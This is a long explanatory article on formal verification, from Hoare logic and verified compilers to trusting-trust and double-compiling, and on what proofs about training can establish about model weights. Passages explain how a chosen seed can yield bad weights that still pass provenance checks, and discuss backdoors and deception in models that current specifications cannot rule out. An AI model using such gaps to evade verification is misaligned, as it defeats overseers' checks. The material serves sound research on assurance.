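# Verifying training procedures and specifications: what it can establish about trained model weights

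## What is written, what is run and what would have to be proved

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that a system meets a precisely stated requirement. It began with ordinary programs, and engineers have since applied it to compilers, operating-system kernels and processor designs. The method is poorly suited to trained AI models. Developers write a training program, collect data and often write down how the model should behave, but the training run produces the model's weights, the file of numbers that is run to answer users. A proof about the developers' own work may or may not apply to the weights.

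### Programs and proofs about them

Even for an ordinary program, the code people write differs from the code the machine runs. Programmers write source code, which is text in a language such as C. A program called a compiler translates that text into machine code, a sequence of numeric instructions that one type of processor can execute.

A formal proof about a program is a chain of steps, each following a stated rule, that ends in a claim about every possible execution. A test covers only the inputs that someone tried. Leroy (2021), in *How can we reason about software?*, traces the idea to three papers, by Alan Turing in 1949, Robert Floyd in 1967 and C. A. R. Hoare in 1969. Hoare (1969), in *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming*, wrote such a claim as P{Q}R: if P is true before program Q starts, R is true when Q finishes. His worked example divides x by y through repeated subtraction,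 leaving a quotient q and a remainder r:

r := x; q := 0; while y ≤ r do (r := r − y; q := 1 + q)

When the program divides 17 by 5, r falls from 17 to 12, 7 and then 2, while q rises from 0 to 3. The proof shows, without testing particular numbers, that x = r + y·q holds before the loop, when r is x and q is 0. Each pass preserves this equation because (r − y) + y·(1 + q) equals r + y·q. The loop stops only when r is smaller than y, so if the program finishes, q and r are the correct quotient and remainder for any non-negative integers x and y. The program never finishes when y is 0, and Hoare's rules leave termination to a separate argument.

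Hoare noted that the proof applies to a running computer only if the compiler and the hardware also behave as the proof assumes. The proof also assumes the associative law, (a + b) + c = a + (b + c), which it uses to regroup the terms in the loop step. Hoare listed that law among his axioms for integers. He named real-number arithmetic among the topics he had not covered, and neural networks run on a machine version of that arithmetic.

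### Training

According to *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025), people have traditionally used machine learning when they have examples of inputs and outputs but no general algorithm for computing the outputs from the inputs. A neural network is a long formula with adjustable numbers called weights. The architecture specifies which multiplications and additions the formula contains and where each weight goes. The architecture and weights together determine what the network computes, and inference software carries out the computation.

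Training sets the weights. A loss function ℓ measures how wrong the network is on one example, and the gradient ∇ℓ lists, for each weight, how fast the loss rises as that weight rises. Gradient descent moves all the weights a little way in the opposite direction:

Wₜ₊₁ = Wₜ − η · (1/b) · [∇ℓ(example 1; Wₜ) + … + ∇ℓ(example b; Wₜ)]

Here Wₜ stands for the weights after t steps, b for the number of examples in the current batch, and η for the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. Practical optimisers add refinements such as momentum but keep the same overall form. *The Butterfly Effect* (Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues, 2025) describes training in general as one update map applied repeatedly, starting from the initial weights.

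A network with a single weight, w, and input x can illustrate this. Its output is w·x, and it is trained on one example with x = 2 and correct answer 6, using the loss (w·x − 6)² and η = 0.1. If w starts at 1, the gradient is −16 and w moves to 2.6. The next gradient is −3.2, which moves w to 2.92, and further steps bring it closer to 3. The code does not contain the number 3, which results from applying a general rule to the data. For comparison, *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) describes a language model with 1.61 billion weights, trained at the company Gensyn on 400 billion tokens (word fragments), with about 4.7 million per step in the main phase.

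The initial weights and the order of the examples are chosen at random. Computers usually get their random numbers from a deterministic formula that starts from a number called the seed, so reusing the seed should reproduce the run. But an ordinary processor, an NVIDIA graphics chip and an Apple graphics chip come with different formulas, so the same seed gives three different sequences. Donaghy and colleagues had to replace these formulas with one that computes the random value at position i from only the seed and i.

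With the architecture, loss and learning rate counted as part of the code, a run is then a function of four things:

W = Train(code, data, seed, order of arithmetic)

### Why the order of arithmetic belongs in the formula

Computers store most non-integers in floating-point form, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits and rounds after each operation. Suppose a machine keeps three decimal digits and has to add 1230, 4 and 4. Working from the left, 1230 + 4 is 1234, which rounds to 1230, and adding the second 4 gives 1230 again. If the machine adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, and 1230 + 8 is 1238, which rounds to 1240. Both orders follow the rounding rule correctly, so floating-point addition is not associative. Real machines keep more digits, but their totals can still depend on the order of addition. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports 102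 different totals from adding the same eight numbers, whose true sum is zero, in different orders.

The update rule is full of sums, over the examples in a batch and inside every matrix multiplication. The graphics chips (GPUs) used for most training split a long sum into pieces, add the pieces in parallel and combine the results. How they split it depends on the chip, the software and the shape of the data. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) reports that the software and the input shapes fix the order of addition in nearly all cases. The exception is an operation called an atomic add, in which whichever part of the chip finishes first adds first. Thinking Machines Lab found that language models don't need atomic adds to produce output, but one widely used routine for computing gradients does rely on them, so the order is more likely to vary in training.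 Evidence from image generation also suggests that differences come mostly from the setup rather than from chance. *Reproducible by Seed?* (Conde, Qi and colleagues, 2026) reran six models under identical conditions and got images identical to the last bit, but generating the same image in a batch with others changed it in most configurations. Engineers can therefore mostly record and fix the order, which is why the formula includes it as an input.

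"Order" here means all the rounding choices. Donaghy and colleagues also had to settle whether a chip rounds once or twice when it multiplies and then adds, and whether it treats extremely small numbers as zero. They distinguish determinism, which means getting the same result every time on the same machine, from bitwise reproducibility, which means getting the same result on different hardware. The deterministic mode in common training software provides only determinism.

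Early in a run, training amplifies even a difference in the last digit. Summers and Dinneen (2021), in *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, changed one weight by the smallest amount that 32-bit arithmetic can represent, kept everything else equal, and ended up with a different model. Kwok and colleagues confirmed that disturbing a single weight early on makes two otherwise identical runs diverge, though they also found that this sensitivity fades quickly as training proceeds. In *Error Diffusion Replaces Latent Weights* (2026), changing only the order of addition separated reruns with the same seed by up to about 0.02 nats of loss (nats are the usual unit for a language model's prediction error). That gap is small, but in some unstable configurations the order determined whether a run stalled. How much these differences matter depends on the property someone wants,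 since two runs can end with different weights but nearly equal accuracy.

### Four statements

Let M be a training method as an algorithm on paper, C the code that is meant to carry it out, and W* one particular file of weights. An argument from the training procedure to the weights uses these statements:

- Theorem about the method: for all data that meet the theorem's conditions, every seed and every order of arithmetic, the weights that M produces have property P.
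- Correct implementation: on the same data, seed and order of arithmetic, C produces the weights that M prescribes.
- Faithful run: W* = Train(C, D, s, o), where D, s and o are the declared data, seed and order, and D meets the theorem's conditions.
- Property of the weights: W* has P.

The last follows from the others. If the run was faithful, W* is the output of C on D, s and o. If the implementation is correct, that output is the one M prescribes. The theorem covers everything M can produce from such data, so it covers W*. The argument is valid, so its conclusion can be false only if a premise is false.

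Suppose a training method ends every update by clipping the weights, replacing any weight above 1 with 1 and any weight below −1 with −1. A short proof in Hoare's style shows that after at least one step all the weights lie between −1 and 1, whatever the data and seed. But floating-point arithmetic has a special value, "not a number", which can appear after an overflow and which common clipping routines leave unchanged. A run that overflows can therefore produce weights that don't lie between −1 and 1. The implementation is incorrect for those runs, even though the theorem is true of real numbers and the code looks like the algorithm line for line.

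Larger systems have the same gap. When developers train language models by reinforcement learning, one program typically generates answers and a second scores them. Rounding can make the two programs compute different probabilities for the same token. According to *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026), training then optimises a different objective from the one the developers wrote down.

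If a premise is false or unproved, W* may still have P, but the argument gives no reason to think so. Someone who wants to know can examine the weights directly. Even when the premises hold, a theorem about the training method establishes only the property it states. *Formal verification of tree-based machine learning models for lateral spreading* (2026) combines both approaches on models that predict how ground moves sideways in earthquakes. Constraints during training guaranteed one of four physical requirements, and a separate check of the finished models found the other three unsatisfied.

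### Theorems that cover most runs

Many results about learning show only that the weights have P for at least a share 1 − δ of seeds, not for every run. If someone fixes the code, the data and the order of arithmetic and then draws the seed at random, 1 − δ is a reasonable degree of confidence that W* has P. That confidence is not a proof about W*, which either has P or lacks it.

That step is valid only if the seed is drawn at random. Suppose exactly one seed in a thousand gives bad weights. A single random seed then gives bad weights with probability 0.1%, but someone who trains with a thousand random seeds, looking for a bad result, finds at least one with probability 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. With five thousand seeds, the probability passes 99%. That person can publish the bad weights along with the code, data and seed. The theorem is still true, the code correct and the run faithful,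 but the 99.9% probability of good weights no longer applies. The cost of training makes this search impractical for the largest models, but an attacker able to construct a bad seed would not need to search.

Researchers also choose seeds for harmless reasons. The experiments in *The Order Is The Message* (2026) use seed 199 because preliminary runs had shown that the model took a roughly typical time to generalise with it; with seed 555, the model failed to complete the pattern it had begun to learn. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that "a single lucky seed is not evidence". The probability in the theorem applies only to a randomly drawn seed, so it doesn't apply to one that someone selected, even honestly. A theorem about all seeds holds however the seed was chosen.

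### The properties people want

So far, P has stood for any property of a model. The properties people hope to prove fall into five groups, which differ in whether anyone can write P down.

| Property | Example | Mathematical definition |
|---|---|---|
| Provenance | These weights came from this code, data, seed and order of arithmetic | Yes: equality with the output of Train, bit for bit |
| Numerical bounds | Every weight lies between −1 and 1 | Yes: an inequality |
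| Privacy | The weights reveal little about any one person's record | Yes, but it describes the method |
| Robustness | Small changes to this image leave its label unchanged | Yes, for a stated input and size of change |
| No harmful intentions or hidden behaviour | The model does not deceive its users and contains no backdoor | No general one; partial ones for special cases |

A provenance claim needs no theorem about the training method, because it is the faithful-run statement itself. It covers where the weights came from but not how they behave. Donaghy and colleagues acknowledge that their audit does not eliminate biases from a model.

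Differential privacy, the standard definition of privacy, compares the results of running a training method M on two data sets, D and D′, that differ in one record. For every set S of possible weights, the probability that M(D) falls in S must be at most e^ε times the probability that M(D′) does, where a small ε means strong privacy. These probabilities are over the method's random choices, so differential privacy is a property of the method, and the most that can be true of W* is that a private method produced it. Privacy also makes provenance harder to check, because a person who checks the run by repeating it needs the seed, and anyone who knows the seed can subtract the random noise that protected the records.

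Robustness is fully a property of the weights. The most widely studied form, according to *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026), takes an input x₀ whose correct class is c and requires the network to output c for every input within distance ε of x₀. A proof covers all of the infinitely many inputs within that distance, but none beyond it.

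Any property that concerns outputs must also specify the arithmetic used to compute them. *TorchLean* (2026) warns that a proof can concern one version of a network while the deployed system runs another, and that most verification methods assume real numbers where deployment uses rounded ones. The usual floating-point standard defines the result of each basic operation exactly, so one can prove how far rounding can shift an answer, or reason about the rounded arithmetic directly, though both take more work than the idealised proof. A speaker in the FAR.AI talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* therefore seems to go too far in calling conclusions that rest on real numbers "completely irrelevant".

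Harmful intentions and hidden behaviour lack formal definitions. *Beliefs about formal methods and AI safety* explains that, for proof engineers, a specification is a formula in a logic chosen beforehand. It does not endorse the idea of capturing alignment in specifications and proving an AI "correct", which it calls the "strawiest man". Narrower requirements can be specified formally. A comment on *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* quotes the example of a DNA synthesiser that provably cannot make certain pathogens. That requirement can be written as a list of forbidden sequences, but there is no such list for "cannot make anything harmful".

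Backdoors, hidden behaviours that appear only on inputs chosen by someone who knows the trigger, lie in between. If the trigger is known, the formula can be "adding it to an input never changes the answer". If it is unknown, the formula has to cover all possible inputs and specify which answers are bad, and nobody has a general definition of a bad answer for a model that writes free text. An intention is harder still to formalize, because it concerns why a model gives an answer, and researchers have not agreed on any condition on the weights that would express it. When a property has no such definition, the theorem about the method cannot be stated, and verifying the code or the run does not supply the definition.

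## Compiler correctness: when a proof about source code holds of machine code

A correct compiler produces machine code that does what the source program does, a property that is easy to write down. Researchers proved it for a toy compiler in 1967 and have since proved it for compilers large enough for industrial use. Their theorems cover every program the compiler accepts, so a programmer who proves something about source code can apply the result to the machine code without reading it.

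### A compiler for sums

According to *Compiling a 50-Year Journey* (Hutton and Bahr, 2017), the first published proof that a compiler is correct appeared in *Correctness of a Compiler for Arithmetic Expressions* (McCarthy and Painter, 1967). The compiler's source language has only constants, variables and addition. Its target machine has numbered registers, each holding one number, and a special register called the accumulator. The machine has four instructions: "li" puts a constant in the accumulator, "load" copies a register into it, "sto" copies the accumulator into a register, and "add" adds a register's contents to the accumulator. It has no jumps, so it cannot run loops.

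The compiler consists of three rules. The variables sit in registers numbered below t, and registers from t upward are free for temporary results.

compile(constant, t) = li constant

compile(variable, t) = load variable

compile(a + b, t) = compile(a, t); sto t; compile(b, t + 1); add t

Take the expression (x + 3) + y. It is a sum, with x + 3 on the left and y on the right, so the third rule gives compile(x + 3, t); sto t; compile(y, t + 1); add t. The left side is another sum, and the same rule turns it into load x; sto t; li 3; add t. The right side becomes load y. That makes seven instructions, which run as follows when x is 5 and y is 2:

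| Instruction | Accumulator | Register t |
|---|---|---|
| load x | 5 | (anything) |
| sto t | 5 | 5 |
| li 3 | 3 | 5 |
| add t | 8 | 5 |
| sto t | 8 | 8 |
| load y | 2 | 8 |
| add t | 10 | 8 |

The rule for sums uses t + 1 for the right operand because register t still holds the result of the left operand. A compiler that used t for both would still translate (x + 3) + y correctly, since loading y needs no free register, so a test of that expression alone would miss the mistake. The compiler would get x + (y + 2) wrong. With the same values, storing y would overwrite the saved x, and the machine would end with 6 instead of 9.

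McCarthy and Painter's theorem rules out such mistakes for all expressions. Let ξ be the values of the variables in the source language and η the state of the machine before the code runs. If each variable's register holds that variable's value, then

outcome(compile(e, t), η) =ₜ a(ac, value(e, ξ), η)

The left side is the machine's state after it runs the compiled code. The right side is the starting state with the value of e placed in the accumulator. The sign =ₜ means the two states agree except perhaps in registers t and above. In the example, the theorem guarantees that the seven instructions leave (x + 3) + y in the accumulator for any x and y, without changing x or y.

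The proof is by induction on the expression. Constants and variables take a few lines each. For a sum a + b, the induction hypothesis is that the theorem holds for a and for b. The code for a leaves a's value in the accumulator, and sto t saves it in register t. The variables are all stored below register t, so they have not changed, and the hypothesis applies to b too. The code for b leaves b's value in the accumulator and changes only registers from t + 1 upward. The value of a is therefore still in register t when the last instruction adds the two. The induction fails without the part of the theorem about which registers stay unchanged, even though a user might care only about the answer.

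McCarthy and Painter assumed that + means the same operation in the source language and on the machine, but not that it is associative or even commutative. Their compiler never regroups a sum, so their theorem also holds for rounded floating-point addition, as long as the source language and the machine round in the same way.

### From hand proofs to a verified machine

McCarthy and Painter wrote their proof by hand, but their stated goal was to have computers check such proofs. Robin Milner and Richard Weyhrauch pursued this goal in 1972 with Stanford LCF, Milner's proof-checking program. According to Gordon's *From LCF to HOL*, their case study was an algorithm for compiling a simple imperative language, whose programs are sequences of commands, into a stack-based machine language.

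Milner had earlier tried, with little success, to have a program find proofs by itself. Stanford LCF instead relied on a person to break each goal into smaller ones, while the program did the detailed work, as *Tactics for mechanized reasoning* (Gordon, 2015) recounts. The system kept whole proofs in memory, and large ones could use up the one megabyte or so available. Milner's next system, Edinburgh LCF, kept only the theorems. It had a special data type for them, and only the logic's rules of inference could create a value of that type. A faulty proof procedure written by a user would therefore fail instead of producing a false theorem. Milner's ideas shaped many later proof assistants, among them Coq (now called Rocq), which Leroy used for CompCert.

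Researchers at Computational Logic, Inc. linked proofs about four parts of a computer system (Bevier, Hunt, Moore and colleagues, 1989, *Special Issue on System Verification*). The parts were a processor design at the level of logic gates, an assembler and linker for a low-level language called Piton, a compiler for a small relative of Pascal, and a simple operating-system kernel. Each proof treated the layer below as the machine. A program in the Pascal-like language could therefore run on the described gates with a proof that it behaved as the language's definition required. The proofs had conditions; for example, J Moore's theorem about Piton applies only to programs that fit in memory and run without error.

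The stack's first processor, the FM8502, could not be manufactured, partly because its design had single gates feeding unrealistically many others. In 1991 Warren Hunt and Bishop Brock designed and verified a successor, the FM9001, which the chip maker LSI Logic produced. Moore changed the parts of the assembler that generate processor code and proved them correct again, so that the rest of the stack could move to the new chip. Matt Wilding then wrote a Piton program that plays a winning strategy in the game of Nim whenever one exists, and proved it correct. Nobody had tested the chip, the Piton software or the Nim program in the conventional way, and Wilding reported that each worked the first time. This result matches what the proofs predicted, but one chip and a few small programs provide little evidence about how reliable such chains are in general.

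### Semantic preservation

CompCert, which Xavier Leroy and colleagues have developed since 2005, applies the same approach to a large subset of C, a common language for critical equipment such as avionics. Leroy's *Formal verification of a realistic compiler* (2009) defines a program's observable behaviour as whether it finishes, runs forever or "goes wrong", together with the sequence of its inputs and outputs. A program goes wrong when it performs an operation that has no defined meaning, such as reading past the end of an array. S ⇓ B means that the source program S can show behaviour B, and T ⇓ B means that the compiled program T can.

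One might ask that S and T have exactly the same behaviours, but ordinary compilers break that rule for good reasons. The C standard leaves some choices open, such as the order in which a program evaluates the parts of an expression. The compiler picks one order, so T can have fewer behaviours than S. A compiler may also delete a division whose result the program never uses. If the division was by zero, S goes wrong and T doesn't. Leroy therefore relaxes the requirement:

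if S cannot go wrong, then for every behaviour B, T ⇓ B implies S ⇓ B

Semantic preservation means that every behavior of the compiled program T is one that the source program S allows. If S can have undefined behavior, the condition guarantees nothing about T, so the programmer has to rule that out.

Let Spec be any property of a behaviour, for instance that the program never opens a valve before stopping the pump. Suppose someone has proved that S cannot go wrong and that all its behaviours satisfy Spec. By semantic preservation, every behaviour of T is also a behaviour of S, so T cannot go wrong either and all its behaviours satisfy Spec.

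The argument does not depend on the content of Spec, so Leroy could prove the compiler correct once, without knowing what its users would later want to prove about their programs. But the compiler's theorem only shows that what someone has already proved about the source program S also holds of the machine code. Whether training has a comparable theorem depends on whether anything in training corresponds to S.

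A verified compiler may reject a program. Its correctness theorem covers only the cases in which the compiler produces output, so a compiler that rejected every program would satisfy it. Leroy leaves it to ordinary testing to determine whether CompCert accepts useful programs.

The 2009 version of CompCert translated its source through eight intermediate languages in 14 passes. Leroy proved semantic preservation for each pass separately. These proofs combine because, if each program does only what the previous one allows, the last does only what the source allows. The development took 42,000 lines of Coq and about three person-years. The compiling algorithms made up 14% of those lines and the correctness proof 76%. In a small set of benchmarks, the compiled programs ran on average 12% slower than those from GCC, a widely used C compiler, at its second optimisation level, and more than twice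 as fast as GCC's unoptimised output.

### Simulation proofs

Semantic preservation concerns whole executions, which can be infinitely long, but Leroy's proofs reduce it to single steps. CompCert's version of C fixes the choices that the standard leaves open, so a program and its machine code each have exactly one behaviour for given inputs. It is then enough to show that the compiled code T does what the source program S does whenever S does not go wrong, because T has no second behaviour that could differ.

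To show this with a simulation proof, one defines a relation between the states of S and T and proves two facts about it. First, the programs' starting states are related. Second, if two states are related and S takes a step, T can take one or more steps with the same inputs and outputs and reach a state related to S's new state. By induction, the programs' states stay related for as long as they run, so the programs produce the same sequence of inputs and outputs.

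Most of the thought goes into the relation. Leroy's main example is register allocation, the pass that assigns a program's many variables to the processor's few registers. Here three variables share one register, R, and the input is 4:

| Source program | Compiled code | Source values afterwards | R afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| a := input | R := input | a = 4 | 4 |
| b := a + 1 | R := R + 1 | a = 4, b = 5 | 5 |
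| c := b × 2 | R := R × 2 | a = 4, b = 5, c = 10 | 10 |
| output c | output R | (unchanged) | 10 |

Leroy's relation requires R to equal a variable that shares it only while that variable is live, meaning that the program may still read its current value. R must therefore equal a after the first line, b after the second and c after the third, and it does. A relation that required R to equal every variable that shares it would fail after the second line, where a is 4 and R is 5, even though this mismatch is harmless because the program never reads a again.

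Given that relation, the rest is a routine check of each kind of instruction. Leroy found that the textbook rules for when two variables may share a register are exactly the conditions required for this check. CompCert uses unproved code to choose which variables share a register and a proved checker to check the result, which is a case of translation validation.

### What the proof takes for granted

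A proof about a compiler replaces trust in the whole compiler with trust in a smaller set of things, the trusted base. Leroy lists four for CompCert:

- the formal definitions of the source language and of the processor's assembly language;
- the parts without a proof, which in 2009 were the parser and related steps at the start and the assembler and linker at the end;
- the software that turns the Coq development into a running compiler;
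- Coq itself.

Leroy worried least about Coq, because a small separate component rechecks every proof. But proof assistants do have errors. Gordon reports that the early rules for making definitions in HOL, a descendant of LCF, were unsound. With a suitable definition, a user could prove one constant equal to both true and false, and from that contradiction prove anything. Two users independently noticed the problem, and extra conditions on the rules fixed it.

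Leroy worried more about the language definitions. No proof can show that a formal definition of C matches the C standard, which is written in English, or what programmers expect. He suggested having experts review the definitions, testing executable versions of them, and proving how they relate to definitions written by other people.

Two years later an outside group produced evidence about where the errors are. *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2011) reports three years of testing compilers with Csmith, a tool that writes random C programs. The group compiled each program with several compilers, ran the compiled versions and compared their outputs. If one version printed a different answer, the compiler that produced it was probably at fault. This method works only for programs with one correct answer. The C standard of the time listed 191 kinds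 of undefined behaviour and 52 kinds where the compiler may choose what the program does, and most of Csmith's complexity comes from avoiding them.

The group reported more than 325 bugs to 11 development teams. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid program and silently mistranslated another. One version of GCC compiled a comparison of 1 and 255 so that the program treated 1 as larger. Makers of safety-critical software often turn optimisation off and review the machine code by hand, but 23 of the bugs in GCC and LLVM, another major compiler, appeared with optimisation off.

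CompCert also had bugs, including six in its unverified front end that silently produced wrong code. In one, the compiled code tested whether −1 was at most a value that could only be 0 or 1, and got false. Partly because of these reports, Leroy extended the proof to cover the rules for converting between integer types. Two more bugs came from the formal definition of PowerPC assembly language. CompCert generated an instruction that reserved 44,432 bytes of memory, but the instruction has only 16 bits for that number, enough for 32,768 bytes. The definition omitted this limit on the assumption that the assembler would catch such values, which it did.

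Yang and colleagues found bugs in the middle part, where optimisation happens, of every other compiler they tested. They found none in that part of CompCert after about six years of processor time. This strongly supports the proof, but Csmith did not then generate floating-point numbers, strings or recursive functions, so the tests add no evidence beyond the proof for those features.

### Compilers that compile themselves

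Leroy wrote CompCert in Coq's own programming language, but CompCert compiles only C, so it cannot compile itself. To get a running program, he had Coq translate the compiler into Caml, then compiled the result with an ordinary Caml compiler. An error in either step could invalidate CompCert's correctness guarantee.

CakeML, a verified compiler for a language in the ML family, avoids this. Its developers wrote the compiler as a function in higher-order logic, generated CakeML source code from that function and then had the compiler compile itself. They have a computer-checked proof that when the resulting machine code runs, the input program produces its output, or runs forever, as the definition of CakeML requires.

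The same reasoning extends to any number of later versions. Let B₀ be a compiler in machine code that preserves the behaviour of every program it translates. Let K₁ be the source code of an improved compiler, with a proof that K₁ translates correctly, and let B₀ compile K₁ into B₁. Since B₀ preserves behaviour, B₁ does what K₁ does, so B₁ is also a correct compiler. B₁ can then compile K₂, and by induction every later Bₙ is correct, provided that each change to the source code comes with a new proof about that code. The step from source to machine code doesn't need a new proof each time.

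The induction also depends on its starting point, the correctness of B₀. In 1984, Ken Thompson described an attack in which a tampered compiler inserts the same tampering whenever it compiles clean source code for its successor. If B₀ is such a compiler, proofs about K₁, K₂ and the rest do not establish that the later compilers are correct.

### Running time and open choices

Semantic preservation carries over only properties of behaviour as the theorem defines it. Leroy's definition includes inputs and outputs but not running time. Suppose a program compares a guess with a secret password of eight lower-case letters, and the programmer makes it check all eight every time so that its running time doesn't reveal which letter is wrong. An optimising compiler could make it stop at the first wrong letter, because the answer is the same. An attacker who can measure the time could then find the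 letters one by one, in at most 8 × 26 = 208 guesses instead of up to 26⁸, about 209 billion. The compiled program would leak the password even though the compiler satisfies the theorem.

Time is the most familiar such side channel, but the timing of memory writes can be another. Two versions of a program can take the same total time but write to memory at different times, and another program on the same machine may be able to detect the difference.

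Proof engineers can prove facts about such quantities if they include them in the model. Wilding's proofs for the FM9001 bounded the number of instructions and the size of the stack. More recent work proves that compilers introduce no timing leaks. Each extension covers only the channels in its model, and attackers have repeatedly found others.

Compilation can also break secrecy when the source leaves a choice open, even if semantic preservation holds. Suppose the source of an email server allows an employee's messages to be listed in any order. The compiled server could list them oldest first when the boss has unread mail and newest first otherwise. Semantic preservation holds because the source allows both orders, but the employee can tell from the order whether the boss has unread mail. Secrecy depends on comparing what the employee sees in two situations that differ only in the secret,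 and the earlier argument about Spec applies only to properties of a single behaviour.

CompCert's source language avoids this problem by leaving the compiler no choice of behaviour, so if the source program's outputs don't depend on the secret, the machine code's outputs don't either. But compiler writers want some freedom, since making a program faster usually means doing something differently. A compromise is to allow several behaviours but require the compiler to pick one, using only information that need not stay secret.

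### Fetzer's objection

Even the verified stack of 1989 ended at a description of logic gates. In 1988 the philosopher James Fetzer argued that proofs can never go beyond such descriptions to the physical machine. His article, reprinted in Fetzer (2001), *Program Verification*, distinguishes programs as abstract objects, which mathematicians can prove theorems about, from programs as causes of what a physical machine does. A proof about an abstract object can be conclusive because it follows from definitions. But compilers, operating systems and processors are physical systems when they run, and people learn how physical systems behave only from experience. Proofs about them therefore depend on assumptions about the hardware that no proof can establish. Fetzer concluded that verification cannot guarantee the performance of any program.

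Ten computer scientists answered Fetzer in a letter, *Editorial Process Verification* (Ardis, Basili and colleagues, 1989). They accused him of attacking a goal that nobody in the field had, an absolute guarantee about execution on hardware, and of ignoring existing proofs about compilers, operating systems and processors. They said his argument would also condemn most of theoretical computer science. Fetzer replied that he had found the goal in published work by Hoare and Edsger Dijkstra, and that the proofs they cited also depended on assumptions about physical systems. He denied having called verification useless, but wrote that people should not pursue it in the false belief that it guarantees performance.

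The letter has the stronger case on the first point, at least as far as Hoare's 1969 paper is concerned, because that paper said that whether a proof applies to a real computer depends on the compiler and the hardware. On the second point, Fetzer is right that a proof about gates does not establish that a particular chip matches its description.

*Fetzer* (Ladkin 2019) gives a very short refutation of the claim that verifying real programs is impossible. Verification compares a program with a specification. If everything satisfies the specification, a single step of logic proves that the program does too, whatever machine it runs on. This refutes the claim in its most general form, but it is little help to anyone who wants a specification with content, which must rule out some things a machine could do.

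McCarthy (1989), in *The Very Idea of Program Verification*, gave a more useful reply. He imagined a program that controls landings at an airport. One specification relates the program's inputs to its outputs by requiring that it clear an aircraft to land only after the previous one has reported leaving the runway. Whether the program meets this specification is a mathematical question. Another specification is that the aircraft land safely, which also depends on sensors, radios and pilots who follow instructions. Whether this one is met becomes a mathematical question only within a theory of how the equipment and pilots behave, and the theory may be wrong. McCarthy concluded that verification is a branch of applied mathematics, with the same philosophical difficulties as any other branch.

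Engineers calculate the load on a bridge although no theorem establishes the strength of a particular beam, and Fetzer's distinction is no reason for them to stop. It also groups all assumptions about the physical world together, although some are far safer than others. Every use of a processor tests whether it adds correctly. But an unverified compiler's translation of a particular program may never be tested, and Yang and colleagues showed how often such translations can be wrong. McCarthy accepted that machines sometimes break, but he thought people would be much better off if that were the usual reason for programs to fail.

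## Checking the compiled program instead of trusting the compiler

Most compilers have no correctness proof. Even when a compiler has one, users still have to know that their copy is the compiler the proof describes. Engineers can avoid both problems by checking the compiled program itself. The methods below differ mainly in the statement they check the program against.

### Thompson's compiler

The best-known reason to distrust a compiler comes from Ken Thompson's Turing Award lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984). Thompson, a co-creator of the Unix operating system, began with a program that prints its own source code and can include any amount of extra material.

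He then showed that a compiler can contain information that its source code lacks. C programmers write special characters as codes such as \n for a new line. Suppose someone wants to add \v for a vertical tab, which computers store as the number 11. The compiler is itself written in C, and the existing version rejects \v, so the programmer first writes a rule that \v means 11, compiles it and installs the result. The programmer can then change the rule to "\v means \v", because the newly installed compiler already translates \v to 11. Every later version does the same, although the number no longer appears in the source. Thompson called this "as close to a 'learning' program as I have seen".

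Thompson altered the compiler so that it recognised the source code of the Unix login program and compiled it to accept a password he knew, as well as the correct one. Anyone who read the compiler's source would have noticed this, so he added a second alteration that recognised the compiler's own source and reinserted both. After he compiled and installed this version once, he restored the original source, and the installed compiler still produced tampered versions of itself and the login program from clean source code. According to Schneier's *Countering "Trusting Trust"*, Thompson tried this on an experimental victim, who noticed nothing even when examining the machine code, because the compiler had also tampered with the tool for displaying it.

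Thompson concluded that no amount of checking source code protects people from untrusted software, and that an attacker could use an assembler, a loader or the processor's internal code in the same way. A Hoare-style proof about the login program would still have been true of its source, but it would not have applied to the compiled program that the machine ran. Thompson also said that people can't trust any code they did not entirely write themselves, but his demonstration showed only that reading the source is not enough. People can still compare the source with the compiled program.

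### Compiling twice

Wheeler (2005), in *Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, described a practical way to make that comparison. Let s be a compiler's published source code and A the compiled copy under suspicion. Compiling s with A should give A again. This check alone is useless against Thompson's attack, since a tampered compiler also reproduces itself. Wheeler's method therefore needs a second compiler, T, from a different origin:

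1. Compile s with T, which gives a compiler X.
2. Compile s with X, which gives a compiler Y.
3. Compare Y with A, bit for bit.

X and A usually contain different machine code because T and A translate programs differently. But if T translated s correctly, X behaves as s describes, so Y is the file that the compiler described by s should produce from its own source. An untampered A is identical to Y, but an A containing Thompson's alterations fails the comparison because Y lacks them.

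The main assumption is that T translates s correctly. T can be slow, have bugs that affect other programs or even contain an unrelated attack. To defeat the test, an attacker would have to tamper with T as well, in a way that affects this source code. The tester can also repeat the procedure with several other compilers. The test also requires that X produce the same file every time and that the machine running the comparison report the result accurately. Wheeler (2009) developed the method further in a dissertation, *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, which includes a formal proof. Wheeler's slides for the dissertation list demonstrations on a small C compiler, a Lisp compiler and GCC.

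A match establishes that A corresponds to s, so we can read s, or prove something about it, and apply the result to A. The match doesn't establish that s is harmless, because if an attacker had put the malicious rule in the published source, Y and A would both contain it.

For ordinary software, a simpler comparison is often enough. A build is reproducible if the same source code, tools and instructions always produce an identical file. Many builds are not reproducible for trivial reasons, such as recording the time of compilation or processing files in whatever order the disk lists them. Projects such as the Linux distribution Debian have worked to remove these differences, so that people can rebuild a program independently and compare it with the published copy. If an attacker breaks into the machine that makes the official release and alters the program, the official file no longer matches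 the others.

But if everyone who rebuilds the program uses the same tampered compiler, they all get the same tampered file. Reproducible builds therefore protect against a compromised build machine, while Wheeler's method protects against a compromised compiler. Both establish provenance without requiring anyone to define what the program should do.

### Translation validation

Bit-for-bit comparison rejects any difference, even a harmless one. Two correct compilers can translate the same program into quite different machine code, and an engineer may have only one compiler's output. In 1998, Amir Pnueli, Michael Siegel and Eli Singerman proposed translation validation, which compares behaviour instead. After each compilation, a separate tool tries to prove that the compiled program correctly implements its source. The tool needs a common mathematical form for both programs, a definition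 of correct implementation and an automatic way to prove that the compiled program meets that definition. Their example was a translator from SIGNAL, a language for control systems, into C.

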